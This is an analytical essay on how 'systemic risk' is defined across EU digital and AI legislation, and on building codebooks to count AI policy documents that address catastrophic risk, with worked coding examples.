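The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its rules on systemic risk apply to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026), the companies that run them must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take measures to reduce those risks. Outside auditors check the work and the European Commission supervises it.

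The act doesn't define systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four categories that companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing.

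The list is not exhaustive. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give further examples, such as addictive behaviour and false health information during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Under this law, a risk can be systemic without any system breaking down. A video feed that keeps teenagers awake qualifies because the platform reaches so many of them. A document that uses the phrase this way may therefore be about the same subject as a chatbot law with "safety" in its title. The categories of public security and public health could include a catastrophe, for instance if a platform helped spread instructions for making a pathogen, but the list doesn't limit them to events of that size.

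Some documents fall under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act because platforms have built AI models into their services. Palumbo's example is Imagine, an image generator in Instagram and Facebook. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform with such a model is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties if it complies with the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. A platform's annual risk assessment might thus be the only public document on the risks of a powerful model, so an analyst shouldn't exclude every document that cites the Digital Services Act.

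### The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

The AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose AI models. All providers of such models have transparency and copyright duties, with some exceptions. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. Article 3(65) defines the term, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in full.

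**"Specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models."** The European Union defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This resembles the relative definitions of "frontier", so the set of models changes as better ones appear. The word "specific" is harder to interpret. Hacker and colleagues discuss three possible meanings:

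- The most advanced models pose a kind of risk that other models don't pose at all. Very few risks would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The most advanced models pose a significantly higher level of the risk. Help with biological weapons would qualify if these models gave attackers much more help than older ones do.
- The risk comes from any capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models share it. Writing text would be such a capability, so false or discriminatory text could qualify.

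Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the test of a significantly higher level prevails. That test fits the act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The Commission's guidelines also assume that high-impact capabilities don't include generic abilities such as producing text.

**"Having a significant impact on the Union market."** A coder shouldn't take the word "market" here as a sign that a document is about economic policy, although the phrase reads like an economic test. Hacker and colleagues consider a purely commercial reading possible but outdated. They prefer to treat the EU market as a legal creation that includes fundamental rights, so that a serious violation of rights can count as an effect on the market. Palumbo suggests more simply that the wording may reflect the AI Act's legal basis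 rather than a narrower purpose. The EU adopted both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act under Article 114 of its treaty, which lets it make rules for the internal market.

The **source of the impact** must be either the models' reach or harm that has happened or can reasonably be foreseen. The harm can be to people's health or safety, to public security, to fundamental rights or to "the society as a whole". This is the broadest part of the definition, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Taken literally, the "or" would allow a model to qualify through wide reach alone, although Hacker and colleagues treat a significant effect on one of the protected interests as necessary.

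In the clause **"that can be propagated at scale across the value chain"**, the value chain consists of the companies that build products on a model and those that use the products. If a model has a flaw, hundreds of applications may inherit it. This clause is the closest to the financial sense, because one failure can spread to many organisations. Hacker and colleagues contrast it with the Digital Services Act, which addresses how harm spreads among a platform's users.

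The AI Act's examples of systemic risk are as varied as its definition suggests. The European Union's *Recital 110* lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but also "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It also includes chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, harm to privacy, and an event whose chain reaction could affect an entire city. Someone could quote selectively from this recital to argue either that the act deals with catastrophic risk or that it does not.

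To decide which models have the heavier duties, the act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must both have these capabilities and pose systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky.

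The presumption could distort estimates of trends. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of guidance on these duties say they assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Suppose that a regulator publishes one notice for each "model with systemic risk", and that the number of such models rises from 10 to 200. A keyword search would find 20 times as many notices, even if the law and officials' concern about catastrophe had not changed.

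### The four risks named in the Code of Practice

The guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers can choose to follow it as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter requires those who do to identify systemic risks in two ways.

One is an open-ended search. The provider lists risks its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, examines their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic. Contributing characteristics include how fast the harm would happen, whether its effects would compound and how hard it would be to reverse.

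The provider must also include four risks that Appendix 1.4 specifies, whatever the open-ended search turns up:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

This list brings "systemic risk" much closer to catastrophic risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a policy template for companies, based mainly on the chapter. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is intended for a developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". The August 2025 version describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. METR notes that its example may not fully follow the Code, so its use of "catastrophic"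 shows how specialists understand the list but doesn't settle what the law means.

The list still doesn't match catastrophic risk exactly. An analyst could reasonably count weapons risks, cyber offence and loss of control as catastrophic, though none of METR's definitions of them sets a minimum number of casualties. Harmful manipulation is more doubtful. Hacker and colleagues note that it partly overlaps with the Digital Services Act, which covers threats to elections and public debate. A company that tests whether its chatbot can change people's votes may be working on a systemic risk under the Code, but few definitions of catastrophic risk would include a slightly altered election result.

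According to Hacker and colleagues, the list was a compromise in negotiations over whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers to society or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. Extreme dangers are more speculative than violations of rights, which may already affect many vulnerable people but make providers' costs harder to predict. Fundamental rights remained part of the open-ended search, but the four named risks cover them only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap and doubt that providers will give much attention to risks that aren't on the list.

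Their doubt is reasonable, since a provider must cover biological weapons but can decide for itself whether to add discrimination. Documents that apply the Code are therefore more likely to concern catastrophic risk than documents that only mention the AI Act. Several matches in one document aren't independent evidence, however. The Future of Life Institute's page, for example, uses "safety", "security" and "systemic risk" just to describe the chapter, and the experts' statement on it contains "frontier AI", so the page would match all four common signal words.

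### The dispute over how much the AI Act covers

Hacker and colleagues consider the AI Act's notion of systemic risk too narrow, mainly because it applies only to the most advanced models. Research on financial crises focuses on how institutions interact, and a crisis can start with an ordinary bank. By the same logic, an older AI model could cause widespread failures if many banks or hospitals relied on it. Hacker and colleagues also cite image generators that are not at the frontier but have produced fake nude pictures of real people on a large scale.

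They propose four criteria for systemic risk:

- the scale and scope of the damage;
- harm to society that goes beyond the sum of the harm to individuals;
- whether the harm could be irreversible;
- complexity, such as close connections that let failures spread.

A legislature could then decide separately which companies must assess these risks. For example, it might exempt small firms to save them money, without implying that small models are harmless. Hacker and colleagues would also remove the requirement that a risk have an impact on the EU market. They think the older Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

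Hacker and colleagues' strongest examples are cases where the act's definition gives odd results. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 made false statements at a rate of 40%, and its successor GPT-4 at 29%. False statements are therefore hard to call specific to advanced models, even though people may be more likely to believe the better model's errors. The most advanced models use more energy, so Hacker and colleagues conclude that environmental damage does qualify. A definition that includes electricity use but may exclude mass misinformation is hard to defend as a ranking of dangers to society.

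Under their alternative, almost any harm that affects millions of people could meet the four criteria, and the regulator would have to decide which cases to pursue. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's chapter want the Commission to do the opposite and state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also say that the EU's AI Office needs far more staff, and a broader definition would give it more work. Other parts of the law can deal with some of the harms that Hacker and colleagues mention. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban is in the act's list of prohibited practices and applies however advanced the system is.

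Palumbo thinks that "systemic risk" means much the same thing in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and that there "may be very little difference in practice". The AI Act's list of protected interests is effectively open, though it looks closed, because it includes the vague term "society as a whole". The two laws protect overlapping interests, and both target large-scale effects on society. Palumbo also cites Recital 118, under which complying with one law can lead to a presumption of complying with the other.

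This argument is convincing about which kinds of harm could qualify, but less so about which risks count in practice, because Palumbo's comparison gives little weight to the word "specific", on which Hacker and colleagues' interpretation depends. Recital 118 can also support the opposite conclusion, because its exception for significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover would be unnecessary if the two laws always covered the same risks. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent in a private conversation is a good example of a risk outside the Digital Services Act, since the danger doesn't depend on a platform spreading anything to its users.

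Uuk and colleagues take the broadest approach. They adopt the AI Act's definition but summarise it as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies, which leaves out the link to the most advanced models. They then reviewed the academic literature to see which risks researchers describe. A search of three databases found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers screened these independently by title and abstract, and the team finally kept 86. From them it derived 13 categories of systemic risk:

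- control, meaning AI systems that act against human interests;
- warfare, which includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons;
- security, power and irreversible change;
- democracy, information, governance and the economy;
- discrimination, fundamental rights, the environment and harm to non-humans.

Two of the 13 categories, control and warfare, clearly include catastrophic risks. Three others, security, power and irreversible change, may include them, depending on the case and on whether the analyst includes slow harm. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden accident, so a definition that requires a single incident would exclude many of them.

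The taxonomy is broad partly because the team searched for "catastrophic risk", "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk", so the 13 categories don't show what writers mean by "systemic risk" itself. The team also described the risks researchers discuss without judging how plausible they are, and the review can't establish what the AI Act requires of companies. Hacker and colleagues also want a broad concept, but their agreement with this taxonomy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Atoosa Kasirzadeh is an author of both papers.

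Before their main search, Uuk and colleagues tested two kinds of keyword search. One looked for documents that contained words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere, and the other looked for complete phrases such as "systemic risk". The reviewers judged 13% of the results relevant with separate words and 25% with phrases. Even with phrases, three-quarters of the results were irrelevant, although the reviewers accepted every kind of large-scale harm. The share of relevant results would have been lower still if they had accepted only catastrophic risk.

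Other researchers use the phrase just as broadly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce these risks. Their expertise included chemical and nuclear dangers, democratic processes, and discrimination and bias. Three measures stood out: sharing safety incident reports and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three could apply to a biased model or to one that helps make weapons.

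These readings affect a count. Suppose an analyst finds 30 documents on the AI Act that contain "systemic risk". Twelve discuss weapons, loss of control or major cyberattacks, and ten discuss bias, elections or energy use. The other eight only explain how a provider notifies the Commission that its model exceeds 10^25 operations.

Under every reading, the analyst can count the first 12 documents and leave out the next ten, because even Hacker and colleagues, who want more harms to qualify as systemic, don't claim that all of them are catastrophic. The eight documents on notification are harder to classify. An analyst who follows the Code has a reason to include them, since a company that notifies a model will probably have to assess it for the four named risks. That gives 20 documents out of 30, or 67%. If the analyst agrees with Palumbo that "systemic risk" covers large-scale harm in general,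 or uses it as broadly as Uuk and colleagues do, the term is too loosely tied to catastrophe to justify including them, and the result is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

Hacker and colleagues' reading of the current law falls between these positions. Under it, an analyst can infer that the eight documents concern the most advanced models, but not which harm officials fear from them. The lower figure is therefore safer for a count of documents that address catastrophic risk, and the eight can be reported separately as documents that support a system for managing it. If the EU adopted the broader definition they recommend, the phrase "systemic risk" would be weaker evidence of attention to catastrophic risk, and even documents on notification might concern models that pose no such risk.

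### One biased model under each meaning

Suppose that employers across Europe use the same general-purpose model, one of the most advanced available, to rank job applications. The model gives lower scores to people whose names suggest a foreign background, which affects two million applicants a year. The table shows whether this discrimination is a systemic risk under each meaning.

| Meaning | Is it a systemic risk? |
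|---|---|
| European Systemic Risk Board regulation | No, because it doesn't disrupt the financial system |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if the model ranks applicants on a platform with at least 45 million users in the EU; no, if employers use it as a separate tool |
| AI Act, as Hacker and colleagues read it | Yes, although the evidence that advanced models are worse is mixed |
| AI Act, as Palumbo reads it | Probably, because it harms fundamental rights on a large scale |
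| The Code's four named risks | No, though the provider may identify it in the open-ended search |
| Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy | Yes, because discrimination is one of the 13 categories |
| Hacker and colleagues' own criteria | Yes, if it causes large-scale harm to society |

The answer is least certain under the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues have to show that the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models, and the studies they cite disagree. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in certain model families. Hacker and colleagues therefore also argue that companies use the most advanced models for more purposes, so each bias affects more people. But this argument depends on a model's reach rather than its capability. A cheaper, older model could have more users and do more damage, in which case the discrimination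 would not be specific to the most advanced models.

Documents about this case might not use the phrase "systemic risk". The AI Act separately treats many hiring tools as "high-risk" systems, under rules that depend on what a system is used for, not how advanced it is. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that also banned the fake intimate images, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. A search for "systemic risk" could miss guidance on those obligations, even guidance that deals with the same biased model.

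None of these answers determines whether the discrimination is a catastrophic risk. It kills nobody and people can still switch the model off, so a definition based on deaths or loss of control excludes it, but one based on money might include it. If the two million applicants lose an average of $1,000 in wages, the total is $2 billion, twice the threshold in California's definition. That definition would still exclude the case because the losses don't come from a single incident and the model does none of the dangerous things on the state's list. An analyst who had copied only the $1 billion threshold would have to count it.

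## Writing coding rules based on the harm a policy addresses

After sorting the senses of each signal word, an analyst needs a codebook, a set of written rules for the people or language models that will classify the documents. If the only rule is "mark every document about AI safety", these coders will apply whichever sense of "safety" occurs to them first, and the count will be little better than one from a word search.

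Political scientists have the same trouble even with ordinary words such as "protest". Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared four codebooks that researchers use to identify protests in texts such as news reports. One requires at least three participants and excludes events at which the protesters are violent, while another has no minimum size and includes violent protests. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows would count under the second codebook but not the first. Halterman and Keith don't consider either definition more accurate, because the two suit different studies. But someone who asks coders to find "protests" without defining the word will get results that mix the two definitions.

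*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) recommends a detailed definition that settles enough real boundary cases to leave no room for disagreement about what the rules mean. It also points out that people can't keep so much detail in mind and fall back on intuition. A reasonable compromise is to give coders a few short questions to answer every time and a separate list of difficult cases to look up when needed.

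### Five facts before a category

Coders should work passage by passage, where a passage is normally a section or subsection. For each one they write down five facts.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What harm does the passage address? | The injury or loss in plain words, such as "deaths from a pathogen". "Safety" and "security" are not acceptable answers. |
| How large could the harm be? | A figure if the text gives one. Otherwise "mass", "limited" or "not stated", with the words that support the answer. |
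| What would cause it? | An accident, deliberate misuse, an AI system acting outside human control, or gradual change. |
| Who must act? | For example a developer, an agency or nobody, and what they must do. |
| Is the text operative? | Yes, if it requires, forbids, funds or sets up something. |

Only then do they assign the passage to a category:

- **Catastrophic risk**, if the harm reaches the threshold that the analyst has fixed. Either the text gives a figure, or the harm is on a list drawn up beforehand, such as the release of a biological or nuclear weapon.
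- **Loss of control**, if the passage concerns AI systems that people may be unable to stop or correct. A rule that a clerk must check benefits decisions doesn't qualify.
- **Slow harm**, if the damage could become very large but would take years to build up.
- **Unspecified**, if the text refers to serious risks without saying what they are.
- **Other**, for everything else.

If a passage fits both of the first two categories, the coder records both. The analyst decides at the start which categories to add up and counts each document once.

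Choosing the category last reduces bias, because a coder who has already decided that a bill is about catastrophe may read an unclear passage to fit that decision. It also lets an analyst who raises the threshold from 50 deaths to 10,000, or a critic who uses a different definition, sort the records again without rereading most of the documents.

The fourth question matters because an operative passage may do little to address a harm. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related enactments by the US Congress between January 2020 and March 2025. Most commission studies, assess AI systems, support AI-related activities, bring people together or call for further governance documents. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. An order to study AI-enabled pathogens and a ban on training certain models would both count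 as operative, so readers also need to know which kind of measure Congress passed.

### Mixed documents, undefined terms and borrowed definitions

A document about several subjects should count if at least one operative passage qualifies. A rule that classified documents by their main subject would miss the loss-of-control provision in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. If a sentence lists several harms, such as fraud and biological weapons, the coder should record each one separately.

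The analyst also has to decide what counts as one document. Suppose a defence act has 30 sections on AI, one of which deals with biological attacks, and the corpus contains nine other laws, none of which qualifies. The qualifying share is one in ten if the whole act counts as one document, but one in 39, or under 3%, if each section does. Either choice is defensible, but the two figures can't be compared. AGORA takes the second approach and divides large mixed laws into their AI-related parts. Most of the 147 enactments are parts of annual defence authorisation acts.

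When a term has no definition, the coder should look for the harm in the passage itself, then in the rest of the operative text, and finally in the preamble. A preamble can explain a duty but shouldn't count by itself. If none of these identifies the harm, the coder should enter "unspecified". Coders shouldn't fill the gap with what they know about the author, because they don't all know the same things. This rule will produce some false negatives. For example, the joint UN submission on "unacceptable risks" would go under "unspecified".

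When a document borrows a definition from another law, the harm may appear only in that law. New York's RAISE Act, for example, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The coder should look up the definition in the other law, use the version in force on the document's date unless the document says otherwise, and record which law supplied it. Borrowing can also go through several steps. The US standards institute NIST (2023) took the definition of "safe" in its AI Risk Management Framework from an international technical specification, and AGORA then adapted its risk tags from NIST's categories.

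Many borrowed definitions specify what a law covers but not what harm it addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes that there is no single, widely agreed definition of AI, though Congress has defined it in earlier laws. If a bill borrows one of those definitions, the coder can use it to identify which systems the bill applies to, but not what might go wrong with them. Coders should also apply a definition only to passages that use the defined term. In SB 53, for instance, the definition of catastrophic risk has no bearing on the plan for a public computing cluster.

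### What AGORA's tags can and can't separate

AGORA already follows several of these rules. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes 77 thematic tags in five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and fields of application. Annotators consider only operative text, only material about AI, and only what a document states or "clearly and directly implies".

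The most useful distinction is between risk factors and harms. A risk factor is a characteristic of an AI system that makes harm more or less likely, such as bias or poor security. A harm is the consequence, such as an injury or a financial loss. "Safety" and "security" are both risk factors in this scheme, so an analyst can't determine from those tags alone which harms a document is meant to prevent. Among the 147 enactments, about twice as many address risk factors as harms.

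The Emerging Technology Observatory says the safety tag covers an AI system's potential negative effects on human life, health, property or the environment. This closely follows NIST, which calls a system safe if it doesn't lead to a state in which any of these "is endangered". Neither definition sets a minimum number of people at risk. The tag therefore covers both provisions meant to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS and a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks. Only the review clearly belongs in a count of catastrophic risk.

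"Security" is the most common risk factor in the 147 enactments, probably because so many of them concern defence. NIST describes a secure AI system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. AGORA applies the tag more broadly. More than half of the enactments with this tag address cybersecurity, including an order to evaluate security products for the Defense Department's mobile devices.

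The harm tags look more promising, but they don't measure scale either. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, defines "harm to physical health/safety" as including "death, injury, or a reduction in lifespan". Its example is a rule on testing a device that detects lesions in the gut, and a law against engineered pathogens would get the same tag. None of the risk and harm tags that these sources explain is limited to catastrophes, so an analyst can use the tags to find documents worth reading, but not to count the ones about catastrophic risk. It would be wise to also read a sample of documents without the tags, since a provision on loss of control might not mention health or security.

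AGORA's annotators tag each segment of a document "standing alone", without considering cross-references or what its defined terms mean. This keeps the work manageable and prevents one definition from adding the same tag throughout a law. But a coder who read SB 53's duty to publish a "frontier AI framework" without the definition of that phrase might see only a requirement to publish a document. The rule distorts counts of segments more than counts of whole documents, because another segment of the same document may mention the harm directly.

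A second annotator reviews every document and discusses disagreements with the first, and the team keeps a searchable record of past questions and answers. This should catch many mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often people disagree, because the second annotator has seen the first one's work. To measure that, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two pairs of annotators who worked independently, and compared the results using Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The overall score was 0.83, which is good, but scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1. They don't say in the paper which tags scored lowest.

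Even a high score is weak evidence that coders agree about a rare category. Suppose each pair finds only one document on catastrophic risk among the 21, but the two pairs choose different documents. They agree that the other 19 don't qualify, so their raw agreement is 90%, and Gwet's AC1 is also about 0.90. Yet they haven't agreed on any document that belongs in the count. An analyst should therefore report the rate of agreement on documents that at least one coder accepted, which is zero in this example.

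### Replacing keywords with a language model

The MIT governance map uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents under the 24 types of risk in the MIT database. The pilot, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues' *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), covered over 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) extended the work to more than 1,000. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that collaborated on the project, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5.

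A test on six documents is enough to reject a poor model, but it shows little about how well a model recognises rare subjects. The map's method found the subject of AI pursuing its own goals in 38 of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied. If the pilot's six documents had been drawn at random from a similar collection, there would have been a 70% chance that none mentioned the subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is under way and that the patterns should be taken as indicative until it is finished.

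The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these as the risks that appear in the most and the fewest documents:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

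"Governance failure" shouldn't be on the list. This category is for the danger that AI regulation and oversight will prove inadequate, and it was also among the most covered risks in the pilot. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, says the model interpreted the category too poorly for anyone to rely on the ranking. Governance-related language, which nearly every AI law contains, is also one reason the model tends to overstate coverage. A summary of the April update by learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, gives "risk management" as an example. Overstating coverage in this way is the same kind of error as counting every use of "safety", except that a reader can't see which word caused it.

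A model still improves on a word search because it can detect a warning about loss of control that uses none of the expected terms, as the rereading of the UN submissions showed. But the ambiguity remains if its category names repeat the ambiguous words. If an analyst asks a model whether each document "addresses AI safety", the model has to apply some sense of "safety", as a human coder would, and may apply a different one to each document.

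Halterman and Keith describe this as a silent failure. Human coders who don't understand a category ask questions, such as whether a strike counts as a protest, and the analyst has to improve the definition. A model can produce plausible labels from the same unclear definition, so the analyst may not notice the problem. Halterman and Keith distinguish scoring errors, which are mistakes in applying a clear rule, from conceptualisation errors, which arise because the rule is incomplete. Even an expert who follows an incomplete rule perfectly can give the wrong answer.

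Halterman and Keith used a simulation to show that a better model fixes only the first kind. In it, an analyst measures the effect of peaceful protests on an outcome, and the true effect is 1. Violent events push the outcome strongly in the other direction. One codebook excludes violence and the other doesn't mention it, so coders who use the second label violent events as protests. Each of the 250 runs combined 10,000 labels from a simulated model with 1,000 from simulated experts and applied a standard statistical correction. With the complete codebook, the estimates were right on average, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, they were wrong no matter how accurate the model was, because the experts' labels contained the same mistake.

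The simulation used artificial data, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be in a count of AI policy, but the logic applies directly. If the coding rules don't specify whether "security" includes stolen payroll data, checking the model's labels against those of human coders who use the same rules won't reveal the problem.

The MIT categories are more specific than the four signal words, but grouping them can bring back the ambiguity. One of the seven broad domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", includes AI that pursues its own goals, but also lack of robustness and lack of transparency, which are among the most covered risks. Anyone who used this domain's total to measure attention to "AI safety" would mostly be counting documents about unreliable or opaque software. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also codes technical scope by recording whether a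 document mentions any of ten technical terms. That can help an analyst find rules on particular kinds of AI system, but it doesn't show why officials made the rules.

Coders need to record the scale of harm separately from its category, because catastrophic risk cuts across categories and can't be isolated by selecting a few of them. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports on an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 risk categories had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes under current trajectories. An analyst who counted every policy in those 18 categories as addressing catastrophic risk would include most of AI policy.

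It would be better to have the model answer the five questions and quote the words that support each answer, so that a human coder can check the quotation instead of arguing about a label. But Halterman and Keith note that models can become less accurate when instructions are long, and cite evidence that a definition in the instructions doesn't always override the meaning a model has already learned. A model might keep assuming "AI safety" refers to catastrophic risk even after reading a rule against doing so, which is another reason to keep the signal words out of the questions.

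### Mentions and provisions

A passage that names a catastrophic harm may still do nothing about it. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 well-known instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit and several companies' safety policies, on how they treat 29 kinds of risk. The scale was as follows:

- 0 if the instrument doesn't mention the risk;
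- 1 if it acknowledges the risk, for example in a preamble, but has no operative provisions on it;
- 2 if it contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices;
- 3 if it also backs them with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

After grouping the 29 risks into eight domains, Franklin found that 58% of the combinations of instrument and domain scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. These instruments therefore cover 42% of the combinations if mentions count as coverage, but only 12% if provisions are required. A keyword search would give a result much closer to 42%.

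The rubric is easy to combine with the fifth question on the coding form. A score of 1 corresponds to text that isn't operative, and the difference between 2 and 3 adds information about enforcement. But the rubric doesn't record whether an instrument is binding, so a company's voluntary policy and a law without penalties can both score 2. Franklin gives Anthropic's policy an average of 2.3 for "Alignment & Control" and the EU AI Act 1.3, even though Anthropic can change its policy at any time.

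Averages can also hide the difference between specific provisions and mere mentions, which the scale is meant to show. The EU AI Act scores 0.5 for "Security & Conflict". If that domain had four risks, the Act could get this score by having specific provisions on one and not mentioning the rest, or by merely mentioning two. An analyst who wants to know how many provisions exist should use the individual scores, which Franklin published with the supporting excerpts.

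Franklin's domain names also reuse the ambiguous words. The "Economic & Systemic" domain has the lowest average, 0.30 out of 3, and Franklin's discussion of it is about problems such as job losses and concentrated AI infrastructure. Someone familiar with the EU AI Act might misread the low average as evidence that instruments neglect the weapons and loss-of-control risks that the act calls systemic.

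The main weakness is that one person assigned all the scores, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would disagree. The line between 1 and 2 is the hardest to draw, since a vague recommendation could fall on either side. If a second scorer moved one in ten of the 1s up to 2, the share with provisions would rise from 12% to 15%. Franklin chose the lower score in doubtful cases, and made the work easy to check by publishing the reasons for each score and inviting corrections. The instruments were also chosen partly for prominence and relevance to frontier AI, so the figures don't describe AI policy in general.

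### Two coders and four real provisions

Each of the following provisions contains one of the signal words. A provision counts as addressing catastrophic risk if it addresses loss of control or harm that meets California's threshold (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).

- **Safety.** Section 25005 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act sets up grants for smart-city demonstration projects "to improve transportation efficiency and safety".
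- **Security.** Section 6504 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The centre must develop guidance against techniques for attacking AI and promote secure adoption of AI by managers of "national security systems", a term defined in another law.
- **Frontier.** California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework.
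- **Systemic risk.** The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk.

A first coder, who reads cautiously, might fill in the form like this:

| | Safety | Security | Frontier | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Transport accidents | Tampering with government AI | Mass casualties or damage | Harm to health, security, rights or society |
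| **Scale** | Limited | Not stated | Above the threshold | Not stated |
| **Cause** | Accident | Attack | Help with weapons, unsupervised crime, evading control | Any |
| **Who must act** | Transport department | NSA | Large developers | Model providers |
| **Operative?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Category** | Other | Other | Catastrophic risk | Unspecified |

This coder counts one provision out of four. A second coder could follow the same rules and reach a different result.

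The transport grants are the easiest to classify, since neither coder would call them a measure against catastrophe. But the quoted provision refers to "smart city or community technologies" and doesn't mention AI. AGORA includes it as support for research and development, but the second coder might argue it doesn't belong in the corpus. Removing it would leave the number of hits unchanged but reduce the total.

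The coders disagree about the NSA's centre because of a definition that the provision borrows from title 44 of the United States Code. The first coder sees an ordinary duty to protect government computers. The second looks up the definition and finds that "national security systems" include those that command military forces or form part of weapons. Tampering with such a system could kill far more than 50 people, so this coder chooses "catastrophic risk". The first coder can reply that the centre's guidance will also protect office software and that the text doesn't mention deaths. The first coder has the better case, because the provision doesn't address a harm that the coder can identify only by imagining an attack on a particular weapon. But the rules as written don't settle which coder is right.

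Both coders accept the California provision if they look up what "frontier AI framework" means. They could disagree if the analyst required at least 10,000 deaths. One could say that the law's threshold is far too low, and the other that a duty covering nuclear and biological weapons covers attacks on that scale. The codebook could settle this by counting any provision that names a harm on the analyst's list, whatever minimum the law sets.

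The AI Act is the hardest case. The first coder relies on its definition of systemic risk, which sets no minimum scale, and enters "unspecified". The second considers that definition too vague to identify a harm and turns to Recital 110, whose examples include biological weapons. The second coder then counts the provision, because the rule for lists requires only one qualifying harm. Coders may consult a preamble when a term is undefined, but the rules don't cover vague definitions. It seems reasonable to allow it in both cases, because the recital explains an operative duty. This wouldn't mean counting every document that mentions systemic risk, such as a notice that only reports a model's computing power.

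The first coder counts one provision out of four, or 25%. The second excludes the transport grants and counts three out of three, or 100%. Two coders would differ less on a whole corpus, since these four provisions were chosen for their difficulty, but both coders were careful and neither broke a rule.

As a practical test of such a codebook, Halterman and Keith suggest that two experts who work separately, using only the written rules, should agree almost perfectly. To get closer to that standard, the analyst can have two people code a small sample, add a rule for each disagreement that exposes a gap, and test the revised rules on new documents, since the coders will remember how they resolved the old ones. The analyst should also keep the coders' answers from before any discussion, because the agreed labels make the classification look easier than it was.

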